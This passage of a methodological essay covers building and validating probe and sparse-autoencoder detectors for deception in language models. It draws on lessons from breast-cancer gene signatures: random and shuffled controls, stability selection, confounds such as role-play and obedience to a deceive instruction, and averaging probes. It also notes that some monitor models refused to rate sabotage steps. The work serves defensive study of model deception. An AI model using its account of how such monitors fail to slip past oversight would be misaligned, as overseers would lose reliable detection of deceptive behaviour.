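3. Keep the features that reappear in at least eight of the other nine. This rule retains about 93% of features whose true chance of reappearing is 95%, and only about 2% of those whose chance is 50%.
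4. Collect the decoder directions of the rejected features, find the main directions among them and keep those that the other dictionaries reproduce. The activations' positions along these directions can serve as a few extra inputs, though they will be harder to describe.
5. Only now use the deception labels. Select from the remaining features with a simple filter, repeat the selection on many random halves of the scenarios (stability selection is a formal version of this), and fit the weights.
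6. Repeat the selection with another dictionary as the anchor, counting matched features as the same when comparing lists.
7. Fit a plain probe to the same transcripts and compare both detectors on framings kept out of training.

Steps 5 and 6 separate the two sources of instability. If the list of features changes mainly between halves of the scenarios, the builder needs more scenarios. If it changes mainly between anchors, more labels won't help, and a smaller or pooled dictionary is the better choice. If the lists change but the scores stay highly correlated, the detectors probably use the same subspace. The builder can then use the scores but shouldn't present any one list as the model's own concepts of deception.

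## Comparing a detector with random and trivial ones

Builders usually compare a detector with chance, using either an AUROC of 0.5 or a P-value for the hypothesis that its scores are unrelated to the label. This test is too easy for gene-expression signatures in breast cancer, because sets of randomly chosen genes often pass it too.

### Random genes that predict survival

Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, first tested three signatures that have no connection with cancer on the 295 patients from the follow-up study of the 70-gene signature. One lists genes whose activity in blood cells changes when people laugh after a meal. Another comes from the brains of mice that had suffered social defeat, and the third reflects where on the body a skin cell came from. For each signature, the team scored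 patients on the first principal component of its genes and split them into two groups at the median score. Survival differed significantly between the two groups for all three signatures.

The team then tested 1,890 gene sets from a public collection that covers all of biomedicine. At the usual 5% significance level, 67% of them predicted survival, compared with 77% of random sets of the same sizes.

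The main experiment compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random signatures of the same size. Using a simple scoring method, the team found that 42 of the 47 predicted survival, so the method could reproduce most of the original claims. But 11 did worse than the median random signature, and only 18 did better than 95% of the random ones (the abstract implies 19). Large random signatures did especially well. More than 90% of those with over 100 genes were significantly associated with survival, as were all 1,000 at each of the two largest sizes, 714 and 1,345 genes.

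### One signal in half the genes

Venet and colleagues traced the result to proliferation. They used data on 36 healthy tissues to find the 1% of genes whose activity most closely followed that of PCNA, a gene active in dividing cells. The median activity of these 131 genes is their meta-PCNA index. They chose the genes without using tumour or survival data, yet 58% of all genes measured in the breast tumours correlated significantly with the index.

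A set of weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose each gene has a correlation r with proliferation, and the rest of its variation is independent noise. The average of k such genes then has a correlation with proliferation of

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r²)

If r is 0.2, the correlation is 0.54 for 10 genes and 0.90 for 100. Some genes become less active as proliferation rises, but the first principal component can give them negative weights, so they raise the correlation too.

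To remove proliferation, the team regressed each gene on the index and kept only what the index did not explain, plus the gene's average. Most of the 47 signatures then lost nearly all their association with survival, although a few kept a strong one. The signatures kept their predictive power when the team shuffled the index among patients before making the same adjustment, so the adjustment itself had not damaged the data. Before adjustment, the signatures' correlations with the index explained about 90% of the variation in their hazard ratios (the death rate in the high-risk group divided by that in the low-risk group).

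Other researchers had tried to remove the effect of proliferation by deleting known cell-division genes from their signatures. Venet and colleagues did this to a stem-cell signature and found that the remaining genes still correlated with the proliferation index far more strongly than genes in general.

Wirapati, Sotiriou and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion three years earlier with 2,833 tumours. In *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer*, they divided each of nine signatures into its proliferation genes and the rest. The proliferation genes alone predicted survival as well as the full signature, and for one signature they did better. The remaining genes usually did worse. Tumour size and spread to the lymph nodes still added information that the proliferation genes did not capture.

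Venet and colleagues object to the inference that if a stem-cell signature, for instance, predicts survival in breast cancer, then stem cells must matter in the disease. They don't dispute that the signatures can help doctors.

### Two replies

In *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus (2013) defended signatures, including their own list of 17 genes. They objected that Venet and colleagues had counted a signature as successful in either direction, whereas a biological theory predicts which patients will do worse. They also argued that a random signature might do well on one cohort but would fail on others. When they tested the mouse signature on other cohorts, its hazard ratios were about 0.8, 1.2 and 1.1, compared with 2.4 originally.

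Requiring a fixed direction is fair, but it does not solve the problem for most signatures. It should roughly halve the share of random signatures that succeed, from 77% to about 38%, which is still well above the 2.5% expected by chance alone.

The argument about cohorts is weaker. A random gene set that picks up proliferation will predict survival wherever proliferation does. Venet and colleagues had already repeated their analysis with a second cohort and a second outcome. The associations were weaker there, but the signatures kept almost the same order, and between 29% and 40% of them beat the best 5% of random ones in every combination of cohort and outcome. The retest by Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus used only patients with HER2-positive tumours, which mostly have high proliferation, so proliferation separates these patients poorly. The mouse signature would therefore probably fail on them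 whichever side is right.

Testing on several cohorts protects against overfitting. The same researchers used an algorithm to build signatures that had hazard ratios above 20 on one cohort but were useless on others. They also accepted the comparison with 1,000 random signatures and added it to their guidelines. Their own signature passed a stricter version of the test, ranking 2nd, 12th and 2nd in three such comparisons.

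Saberi Ansar, Eslahchii and colleagues (2019), in *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer*, shuffled the patients' outcomes instead of drawing random genes. Of 48 published signatures, 40 predicted the real outcomes significantly better than the shuffled ones. This shows that those 40 have some association with survival, which Venet and colleagues had not denied, but not that they predict it better than random genes do. The paper also reports that most random signatures failed its test, but its P-value adjustment made the test much stricter than the usual 5% level.

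### Six controls for a detector

A detector builder can do the same by building control detectors from meaningless ingredients and checking that the real one does better. Each control rules out a different explanation for a good score.

| Control | How to build it | What beating it rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Draw probe weights at random and choose each sign on the training data | Almost any direction separates the classes | The trained direction follows topic or format |
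| Random feature sets of equal size | Draw features at random and fit their weights to the real labels | The choice of features added nothing | The chosen features are better at reading a misleading cue |
| Shuffled labels | Shuffle the labels, then repeat selection, fitting and testing | Overfitting, or test data leaking into training | The real labels coincide with a misleading cue |
| Randomly initialised model | Reset the language model's weights and train a new probe on its activations | The signal was in the input and survives any network | The trained model computes something other than deception |
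| Random SAE dictionary | Fix the SAE's encoder at random directions and train the rest | Any large dictionary would have done as well | The features' labels are wrong |
| Words only | Train a classifier on word counts, or have a language model judge the text | The wording gives the label away | The probe reads a cue that the text classifier missed |

A random set of SAE features is easy to beat if most of them are rarely active, so a fairer control uses features that are active about as often as the chosen ones. If the transcripts come in matched pairs, the builder should shuffle labels by swapping them within pairs. The words-only classifier's input should include the prompt if the prompt can influence the activations. In the standard recipe the prompt reveals the label, so comparing the detector with this classifier is informative only on test data built in another way.

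A builder can express the result as an empirical P-value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper arguing for stricter statistics in the study of neural networks, gives the formula

p = (1 + number of random versions that do at least as well) / (number of random versions + 1)

Suppose a detector uses 50 SAE features, and 30 of 1,000 random sets of 50 features match or beat its AUROC. The p-value is then (30 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.031. The added 1s count the real detector as one of the draws, which prevents a p-value of zero. With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 1,000, the estimate is fairly precise, since the true share of random sets that match or beat the detector is probably between 2% and 4%.

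A small P-value doesn't mean a large advantage. If the detector has an AUROC of 0.86 and the median random set has 0.84, choosing the features added only 0.02. The builder should report both AUROCs. A builder who tried ten detectors and kept the best must also give each random version ten tries and keep its best.

### What random controls have found

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used random directions to check probes that distinguish test situations from ordinary use. The trained directions reached AUROCs of at least 0.7 on a test set of MASK prompts and real conversations, while the random ones stayed close to 0.5 in all six models. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3, so the random directions had to average about 0.5, and the informative result is how tightly they grouped around it. But with only ten draws, the smallest possible P-value is 1/11. The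 MASK prompts and real conversations also differ in many ways besides whether they are tests, and a comparison with random directions can't show which difference the probe uses.

Randomly initialised models are often a much harder control to beat. *The Dead Salmons* takes its name from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" brain regions, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests. The paper trained probes on BERT, an early Google language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It then reset BERT's weights at random 100 times and trained new probes each time. Probes on the trained model clearly beat guessing at every layer, but they did not significantly beat the probes on random models at any layer.

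A probe can classify many reviews even when a network's layers are random, because those layers scramble the words' representations without erasing them, and words such as "awful" are often enough to classify a review. In a second test, which involved labeling parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model beat the random versions. In a third, probes estimated the location of places from their names. A random network kept much of the geographical information in the word representations, but the later layers of the trained model clearly did better.

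None of these tasks involved deception, but the control seems well suited to the standard recipe. Even a random network mixes information from the prompt into the activations on the reply, so a probe might tell the two prompts apart without the model representing any intention. The paper also suggests controls that need less compute, such as rotating the activations at random. Rotation is useful for testing claims about individual features, but not for testing an ordinary linear probe, because training can rotate the probe's weights to match and produce the same scores.

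*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem with the usual scores for how interpretable SAE features are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. One version had random decoder directions and another had random encoder directions. A third started from random decoder directions and could change them only slightly, keeping each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or above.

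The third version nearly matched ordinary SAEs, with features scoring 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.69 for classification, compared with 0.72. But this version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of about 0.6 with a learned direction, whereas two unrelated directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Even this limited freedom to move from the starting point may be enough to learn real features.

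The random encoder is the better control for a detector, because a detector reads the feature strengths that the encoder computes. With a classifier limited to one feature, Korznikov and colleagues got an accuracy of 0.65 with a random encoder and 0.70 with an ordinary SAE. Guessing gives 0.50, so the random encoder achieved three quarters of the ordinary SAE's improvement over chance. Among more than 70,000 features, some will match a concept by luck. The tasks covered subjects such as professions, languages and news topics, so the figure for deception could be quite different.

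### When the words are enough

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that detect harmful requests. The probes exceeded 98% accuracy on data like their training data, but a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%. The probes may do more than rely on words, but this dataset can't be used to show that they do.

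Rewritten requests gave stronger evidence. The team had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes flagged only 0 to 17%. They also flagged 40 to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

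On unfamiliar datasets, the probes caught at most 43% of harmful requests and sometimes none. These figures depend on one threshold, so they may understate how well the probes ranked requests. The models themselves classified at least 96% of requests correctly when asked directly, so the probes missed information the models could use.

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, but the evidence points at least as much to the training data as the cause. The harmful and harmless requests in that data came from different collections with different styles. After the Google DeepMind team balanced such differences, its plain probe transferred well.

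For longer transcripts, a language model that reads the text is a more demanding control than word counts. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares probes for sabotage with language models that rate each step of a task from 0 to 100 for how suspicious it looks. Some of these models refused to judge certain steps, or their provider blocked the request, so a fair comparison should use only steps that both methods scored.

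### What could play the part of proliferation

If deception probes share a dominant signal, role-play and fiction are obvious candidates. In 2025, Parrack and colleagues tested probes built with the standard recipe and, according to Natarajan and colleagues, found that the probes often flagged innocent fiction and role-play as deceptive. Levy (2024) had found that similar classifiers caught most lies but raised many false alarms, and that they were better described as separating the recall of facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Probes could easily learn this from the standard recipe, since a model prompted to act as a deceptive person is also playing a part unlike its usual one.

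A probe may also respond to the instruction to deceive instead of the deception itself. When researchers instruct a model to deceive, every deceptive example is also an example of obeying that instruction.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how completely two such signals can be confused. In its game, the prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, and the model should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. The true value and the answer the game requires are always the same with allies, so a probe trained on those conversations could be detecting either. They always differ with rivals. A probe trained on ally conversations, using a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to play the game, had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in rival conversations, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer.

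A probe trained on both kinds of conversation identified the true value perfectly. It also had about twice as many training examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the two signals. Training on allies does not always produce a probe for the required answer, either. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret was, the ally-trained probes still tracked the true value, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

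Jayabahu also found a reason to fix a probe's direction before testing it. When he retrained the probe for each of 14 system prompts, its AUROC with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained on one other prompt and left unchanged scored at least 0.875 on all 14. In the worst case, both probes had perfect accuracy with allies, so ordinary validation would not have distinguished them.

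Random directions and shuffled labels would not expose a probe that reads obedience or fiction, because its signal is real. A builder can look for such a signal in the way Venet and colleagues looked for proliferation:

1. Collect only honest responses, some with fiction or role-play and some without, and train a direction on each contrast. Do the same for responses that follow or ignore a harmless instruction. Like the meta-PCNA index, these directions use no information about the outcome.
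2. Score the deception test set along each direction. If the fiction direction has an AUROC of 0.80 and the deception probe 0.82, the test set provides little evidence that the probe detects deception.
3. Train deception probes with many different prompts, and check whether those whose scores correlate most with the fiction direction also have the highest AUROCs.
4. Fit a regression of every activation on the fiction score, keep what the score does not explain, and retrain the probe. Repeat this with the fiction scores shuffled between transcripts, to check that the adjustment itself does no damage.

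Deleting the SAE features labelled "fiction" is not enough, just as deleting cell-division genes was not, because those that remain can still carry the signal. If every deceptive transcript in the data is fiction, regressing out fiction will also remove the signal for deception, just as correcting for a batch effect removes the signal for the outcome when the two coincide.

The evidence so far does not suggest that one misleading signal is as dominant in deception datasets as proliferation is in breast cancer. Signatures that did well on one breast cancer cohort also did well on the other, whereas the standard deception probe was nearly perfect on one of Natarajan and colleagues' datasets and worse than chance on another. Different datasets seem more likely to have different misleading signals, so a builder should repeat these checks on each one.

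A shared signal would also do more harm in a deception detector than in a gene-expression signature. A signature that measures only proliferation still helps doctors, because fast-growing tumours are more dangerous. But most fiction and obedience are harmless, so a deception detector that responds to them will mainly produce false alarms.

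## Combining runs and datasets into a consensus detector

A builder can combine several detectors instead of choosing one. Combining detectors built on resamples of one dataset removes choices that depend on a few transcripts, but every resample still has the dataset's faults. Combining independent datasets can also remove the peculiarities of each one. A builder can combine related features too, so that near-copies are counted together instead of displacing each other from a list.

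### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann published a method for combining resamples in 2010 and called it stability selection.

1. Draw half of the examples at random, without replacement.
2. Run the selection method on that half, for instance a lasso or a t-test that keeps the top 100 features.
3. Repeat this many times, and record the share of half-samples in which each feature was selected.
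4. Keep the features whose share is above a threshold π, which must be more than 0.5.

The method comes with a limit on how many features unrelated to the label will get through on average:

expected false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

Here p is the number of candidate features and q is the average number selected from each half-sample. For an SAE with 16,384 features, q = 100 and π = 0.9, the limit is 100² ÷ (0.8 × 16,384), or about 0.76. The final list should therefore contain less than one false feature on average, however long it is.

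The limit comes from pairing the half-samples so that the two halves in each pair have no examples in common. An unrelated feature has at most a q/p chance of being selected from one half, and so at most a (q/p)² chance of being selected from both. A feature that passes the threshold of 0.9 is missing from fewer than 10% of the halves, so it must have been selected from both halves in at least 80% of the pairs. Since an unrelated feature is selected from both halves in at most a fraction (q/p)² of pairs on average, its probability of reaching 80% is at most (q/p)²/0.8. Multiplying by p, the largest possible number of unrelated features, gives the formula.

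This argument needs three assumptions. The examples must be independent, so a builder should split the data by scenario, not by transcript. The selection method must do no worse than random guessing. All unrelated features must be equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful for SAE features because many are almost never active. If only 2,000 of the 16,384 are active often enough to be selected, p is effectively 2,000 and the limit rises to 6.3.

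The limit depends more on q, the number selected each time, than on the threshold π. Lowering π from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the limit from 0.76 to about 3, while raising q from 100 to 300 with π still at 0.9 raises it to about 7.

A strict threshold can also exclude every gene. Yu and colleagues counted how often each gene appeared in their 500 lists of 100 genes. For tumours with the oestrogen receptor, the most frequent gene was on 321 lists (64%) and the next on 286 (57%). A threshold of 0.9 would have kept no genes, and a threshold of 0.6 only one, although the lists had an average AUROC of 0.70. For tumours without the receptor, the top gene was on 445 lists (89%), but part of this difference comes from the sampling. Each draw took 80 patients, from 221 with the receptor or 123 without it, so two draws shared about 29 patients with the receptor or 52 without it.

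Selection counts can be low because features are near-copies of each other. Boulesteix and Slawski warn that highly correlated genes share the top places in a ranking, so each may appear there less often than an equally informative uncorrelated gene. If a lasso picks one of three near-copies at random, it will select each in about a third of the half-samples, and all three will miss the cutoff even though their shared signal was selected every time. A builder can avoid this by grouping near-copies first and counting the half-samples that select any member of the group.

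Haury, Jacob and Vert (2010), in *Improving stability and interpretability of gene expression signatures*, tried a version of stability selection on two breast cancer datasets. They found the original rule hard to apply with a lasso, because the share of runs that select each feature rises as the penalty falls, so the result depends on the lowest penalty tried. They instead divided each share by the total of all the shares at the same penalty, and took each feature's highest value across penalties. Accuracy did not change. The lists from five training sets overlapped more than before but remained very inconsistent, even though any two of the training sets had three quarters of their patients in common.

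### Why two studies of ensembles disagree

Ensemble selection also runs a selection method on many resamples, but it can merge the results in other ways, such as adding up each feature's ranks. Abeel, Helleputte and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Robust biomarker identification for cancer diagnosis with ensemble feature selection methods*, using four datasets with 45 to 102 samples each. They ran recursive feature elimination on 40 bootstrap samples and kept the genes with the lowest total rank. They reported that Kuncheva's index rose by up to almost 30% and classification performance by about 15%, with the largest gains for short lists.

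Haury and colleagues tested three ways of merging gene lists with each of their eight selection methods, and none significantly improved accuracy. With their best classifier, recursive elimination had an AUROC of 0.62 alone and between 0.61 and 0.63 in an ensemble. The t-test had an AUROC of 0.66 alone and 0.65 in every ensemble.

The two teams differed mainly in how they measured stability. Abeel and colleagues compared lists from random draws of 90% of the same patients, so any two draws shared about 90% of their patients. Haury and colleagues also saw recursive elimination become more stable when the groups shared patients, but the gain seemed to vanish when the groups shared none or came from separate datasets. Averaging over bootstrap samples selects the genes that do well in one group of patients, which helps only if the next group is nearly the same.

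Abeel and colleagues also started from an unstable method, recursive elimination, which removes genes in steps. In their tests, ranking all the genes once by their weights in a linear classifier was much more stable, though the ensemble did better than both. Ensembling has less to improve in a t-test. It also has less to improve in a difference-of-means probe, because the average of many bootstrap means is almost exactly the mean of the full dataset. In Haury and colleagues' comparison, recursive elimination remained less accurate and less stable than a single t-test even as an ensemble.

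The tasks also differed. Abeel and colleagues separated tumours from normal tissue, or one kind of cancer from another, while Haury and colleagues predicted relapse, which has a much weaker signal in gene expression. This could explain why only Abeel's team saw better accuracy, but neither study tested this explanation.

An ensemble can stabilise a gene list that predicts poorly. In Haury and colleagues' study, ensembles significantly improved stability for only two selection methods, relative entropy and the Bhattacharyya distance, which both favour weakly expressed genes with outliers. With relative entropy, the AUROC stayed at 0.58 or 0.59, below the 0.62 for random genes.

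Eichner, Wrzodek and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of Toxicogenomics Approaches for Assessing the Risk of Nongenotoxic Carcinogenicity*, merged the rankings of four selection methods over 25 subsamples to predict which chemicals cause liver tumours in rats. On data from earlier studies, the merged lists were more accurate on average than the lists those studies had published. This only weakly supports ensembles, because the comparison does not separate the effect of merging from that of using different selection methods.

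An ensemble can help most when the method used to build the detector is unstable, as with a lasso, a greedy search or an attention probe that starts from random weights. The gain is real only if it also appears between halves of the data that share no scenarios.

### Features that recur across datasets

Rank aggregation combines datasets by ranking the features in each one and merging the ranks, which avoids comparing scores on different scales. The merging method affects which features are selected. Suppose one feature ranks 2nd, 3rd, 4th, 5th and 4,000th on five deception datasets, and another ranks 700th on all five. The second has the better average rank (700 against 803), but counting appearances in the top 100 favours the first, which has four while the second has none. A third method orders features by a high quantile of their ranks, which favours features that never do badly. This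 suits a detector whose features must all work on every kind of deception. Haury and colleagues advise against averaging ranks because ranks vary so much from sample to sample.

More complicated ways of merging rankings may not be worth the trouble. Boulesteix and Slawski had five gene rankings from their leukaemia data, and only one gene appeared in the top ten of all five. They merged the rankings using the average rank, the 90% quantile and a method based on Markov chains. All three merged lists contained the same ten genes, and the Markov chain list differed from the average-rank list only in the order of two neighbouring genes.

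For SAE features from a single dictionary, a builder can calculate how many datasets a feature should recur in. Suppose each of five deception datasets yields a list of the top 1% of 16,384 features, and features unrelated to deception appear on each list independently. The last column is for a useful feature that has a 50% chance of appearing on each list.

| Datasets in which a feature must recur | Unrelated features expected to pass | Chance that the useful feature passes |
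|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 5 | 16 | 81% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.16 | 50% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 0.0008 | 19% |
| All 5 | 0.000002 | 3% |

Requiring a feature to be selected at least three times out of five is reasonable, since a stricter rule removes almost no additional false features but loses many useful ones. A builder should also require the feature to point the same way each time.

In *A Data Similarity-Based Strategy for Meta-analysis of Transcriptional Profiles in Cancer* (2013), Qiu, Lu and colleagues extracted 633 gene lists from 223 breast cancer datasets. Each list came from a comparison of two groups of tumours. The researchers clustered similar lists and chose the largest cluster related to metastasis, which had 11 lists covering 6,526 genes in total. They kept the 50 genes that appeared on all 11 lists and changed in the same direction in each.

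The 50-gene consensus signature separated patients with good and poor outcomes in all 11 datasets that Qiu and colleagues had kept for validation. The 70-gene signature did so in nine and the 76-gene Rotterdam signature in seven. However, the consensus signature's c-index, a version of AUROC for survival data, was similar to those of older signatures. It also shared only five genes with the 70-gene signature and two with the Rotterdam signature, so the consensus did not establish which genes belong in a signature.

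The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the clustering step selected lists that resemble each other, and such lists are bound to have genes in common. They may also resemble each other for the wrong reason. Only two of the 11 lists compared patients with and without metastases. Five compared low-grade with high-grade tumours, and the other four compared tumours by receptor status or subtype. The 50 genes therefore describe aggressive tumours in general. Similarly, a builder who kept only the deception datasets whose features agreed could end up with a detector for something those datasets all contain, such as role-play. It is safer to choose datasets by how they were made, before looking at the features.

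### Pathways, networks and groups of features

If different genes reflect the same biological process, combining them before selection might give more stable signatures. In 2007, Chuang and colleagues published a method that does this with a map of protein interactions. The method searches the map for groups of connected genes whose average activity is strongly related to outcome, and uses each group's average as one feature (Staiger, Cadot and colleagues, 2012, *A Critical Evaluation of Network and Pathway-Based Classifiers for Outcome Prediction*). Chuang and colleagues reported that these groups were more reproducible than single genes and predicted outcome better. According to *Google Goes Cancer*, another study of network methods, accuracy on the van 't Veer data was 8% higher than with the original 70 genes.

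Haury, Jacob and Vert used a similar map in a graph lasso, which penalizes pairs of interacting genes instead of single genes. It therefore tends to select connected genes but lets each have its own weight. Its gene lists overlapped more than those of an ordinary lasso, and stability selection increased the overlap further. Accuracy again stayed about the same.

Abraham, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction of breast cancer prognosis using gene set statistics provides signature stability*, averaged the expression of the genes in each of 5,414 published sets and ranked the sets in each of five breast cancer datasets. No single gene ranked in the top 130 or so in all five datasets, but several sets ranked near the top in all five, even when the lists were much shorter. The best AUROC was about 0.7 with either sets or single genes. Genes involved in cell division dominated the ten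 best sets, so the signal shared across the datasets was mainly proliferation.

Staiger and colleagues tested Chuang's method and two others on six breast cancer cohorts, training on one cohort and testing on another in all 30 combinations. None of the methods beat a simple classifier based on single genes, even when the researchers changed the number of features, restricted the single genes to those on the map, enlarged the training set or used only receptor-positive tumours. Staiger, Cadot and colleagues (2013) drew the same conclusion in a follow-up, *Current composite-feature classification methods do not outperform simple single-genes classifiers*.

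Staiger and colleagues' most damaging test kept the structure of the networks and pathways but shuffled the gene names. For the two methods tested, 25 shuffled versions predicted about as well as the real one. So many genes are related to outcome in breast cancer that a search will find informative groups even in a meaningless network. Chuang and colleagues had reported that their real network beat random ones. Staiger and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the earlier studies' procedure, which ranked the features again on the test dataset.

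Staiger and colleagues also questioned the gain in stability. Fifty groups contain many more than 50 genes, and longer lists overlap more. When they compared the groups with equally long lists of single genes, only one combination of method and gene sets still produced more overlap, and on a second measure none did.

Abraham and colleagues asked whether the same gene sets rank highest in different datasets, not whether the same genes do, so this does not quite contradict them. The average of many correlated genes is less noisy than any one of them, so a set's rank should vary less between datasets than a single gene's. That stability comes from the averaging and is not evidence that the sets describe the biology correctly.

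Groups of SAE features could help a detector in the same limited way. In Abraham and colleagues' results, sets of genes that rise and fall together across almost two thousand samples tended to get the largest weights, while sets defined by the genes' known functions were spread more evenly through the ranking. One possible reason is that a functional set can mix genes that become more active in dangerous tumours with genes that become less active, and these cancel in the average. These results suggest that a builder should group features by how their strengths vary together on ordinary text rather than by their verbal labels. Shuffling the features between groups while keeping the group sizes fixed, as Staiger and colleagues did with genes, will show whether the grouping helps.

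### Averaging probes

A builder needs to scale probe directions before averaging them, because otherwise a probe with larger weights would dominate. One way is to run every probe on the same reference transcripts and divide each direction by the standard deviation of its scores. For linear probes that read the same activations, averaging the scaled directions gives the same ranking as averaging the scaled scores. The averaged direction is a single linear probe, so it takes no more compute to run than one of the original probes. For attention probes, or probes on different layers, a builder can only average the scores.

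Averaging the two probes from the earlier example, with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), gives the direction (1, 0), because their scores have the same standard deviation. The average keeps the activation that both probes weight equally and drops the one they weight with opposite signs. Its scores correlate at 0.96 with those of each original probe, whereas the two originals correlate at 0.83 with each other.

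The benefit of averaging probes depends on how strongly their scores correlate within the honest transcripts and within the deceptive ones. Suppose each probe has an AUROC of 0.70, its scores are normally distributed in each class, and every pair of probes has the same correlation c within each class. Averaging K probes then divides the noise variance by K/(1 + (K − 1)c).

| Correlation within each class | AUROC of 6 averaged probes | AUROC with unlimited probes |
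|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The first row uses the correlation among the six similar prompts of Natarajan and colleagues, so an ensemble of reworded prompts probably gains little. That correlation covers honest and deceptive transcripts together, and it may differ within each class. Probes trained on differently built datasets should add more, if each works on the kind of deception in question.

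Averaging suits probes that look for the same kind of deception. When they look for different kinds, it can hide a correct alarm. Suppose one probe out of six gives a lie a score 4 standard deviations above the honest average, and the other five score it at the honest average. The mean of the six scores is 4 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67. If the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.30, the mean score of honest transcripts has a standard deviation of about 0.65, so the lie is only about one standard deviation above the honest average and looks ordinary.

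Averaging also fails when two probes' scores correlate negatively, because it cancels much of what each probe has learned. Scores can correlate negatively when the probes' datasets define deception differently.

### Errors that every dataset shares

Abraham and colleagues averaged the predictions of 25 classifiers, each trained on a random two thirds of a dataset, because averaging reduces the variance of predictions without increasing their bias, though it does not reduce the bias either.

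Suppose a probe should ignore whether a transcript is fiction, so the correct weight on an activation for fiction is 0. In every available dataset, liars are role-playing more often than honest speakers, which pushes the weight up by 0.4. In a single dataset, sampling noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, so a weight of about 0.4 could easily be noise. Averaging 25 independent datasets reduces the noise to 0.5 ÷ √25 = 0.1 but leaves the weight at about 0.4, so the mistake now looks like a well-established finding.

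Errors that differ between datasets tend to average out. If liars give longer answers than honest speakers in some datasets and shorter answers in others, the weights on length will partly cancel. But the number of datasets is a poor guide to how reliable a consensus is, because averaging does not remove faults that the datasets share. Twenty-five datasets built with the standard recipe are likely to have the same faults, since the deceptive examples in all of them come from an instruction to deceive.

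Stability selection has the same weakness. It limits false selections, but it counts a selection as false only if the feature is unrelated to the label in the kind of data the builder collected. If role-play correlates with lying in that data, a fiction feature counts as a correct selection and will pass even the strictest threshold.

Averaging can also hide the result from a dataset that would reveal the problem. Suppose a builder replaces one of the 25 datasets with one in which the honest speakers play roles and the liars do not, and the fiction feature's weight in that dataset is −0.4. The average falls only from 0.40 to 0.37. A rule that rejects any feature whose weight changes sign in that dataset would remove the fiction feature.

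Giving every dataset such a veto would be too strict, as the 3% in the table of recurring features shows. A builder can instead require features to recur in most of the ordinary datasets and reserve the veto for datasets designed to break a suspected link, such as that between lying and role-play. These datasets need to be large. With a true weight of −0.4 and noise of 0.5, the estimated weight would be positive about 21% of the time, so the fiction feature would survive. With four times as many independent scenarios, this would happen only about 5% of the time.

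## Choosing between one detector and one for each type

A consensus detector works best when all the positive cases have something in common. If one name covers several different things, a builder may do better with a separate detector for each.

### One name for several diseases

"Breast cancer" is one name for several kinds of tumour. According to *Gene expression profiling and histopathological characterization of triple-negative/basal-like breast carcinomas*, the largest difference in overall gene expression is between tumours with and without the oestrogen receptor. *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* found three natural groups of tumours: those with high activity of HER2 (another receptor that drives growth), those with the oestrogen receptor but without high HER2 activity, and those with neither.

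A signature built on all patients can look accurate just by distinguishing such groups. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients have tumours with the oestrogen receptor and 20% of them relapse, while 40% of the other 300 relapse. A signature that detects only receptor status would have an AUROC of 0.61 on the whole cohort and 0.50 within each group. Doctors would learn nothing from it beyond the result of the routine receptor test.

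Real signatures come fairly close to this. Most of the nine in the meta-analysis rated almost every tumour without the oestrogen receptor, or with high HER2, as high-risk, and rated the slow-growing tumours among the rest as low-risk. The signatures mostly measure proliferation, which is high in both receptor-negative and high-HER2 tumours, so they reflect the subtype only indirectly. Still, a patient whose tumour lacks the receptor learns little about how her risk compares with that of similar patients. *Systematic assessment of prognostic gene signatures for breast cancer* found only three signatures that predicted metastasis within the first five years in such patients, and notes that most signatures came from cohorts with mostly receptor-positive tumours.

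Researchers who studied the groups separately found different biology in each. Yu and colleagues linked metastasis to cell death and cell division in receptor-positive tumours, but to growth regulation and a family of signalling proteins in receptor-negative ones. *A robust classifier of high predictive value to identify good prognosis patients* describes seven immune genes that together mark a good prognosis in receptor-negative disease. A search over all patients could easily miss these genes, because proliferation genes dominate the ranking.

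### What specialising gains and costs

Kim compared signatures for receptor-positive patients with signatures for all patients. With 200 training patients and the same simple classifier, the average error was 35.9% for receptor-positive patients and 38.7% for all patients.

However, Kim measured the two error rates on different patients, testing the specialised signatures on receptor-positive patients and the general ones on a mixture of receptor-positive and receptor-negative patients. If outcomes are harder to predict for receptor-negative patients, the general signatures would have a higher error rate even if they did equally well on receptor-positive patients. A fairer comparison would test both kinds on the same receptor-positive patients.

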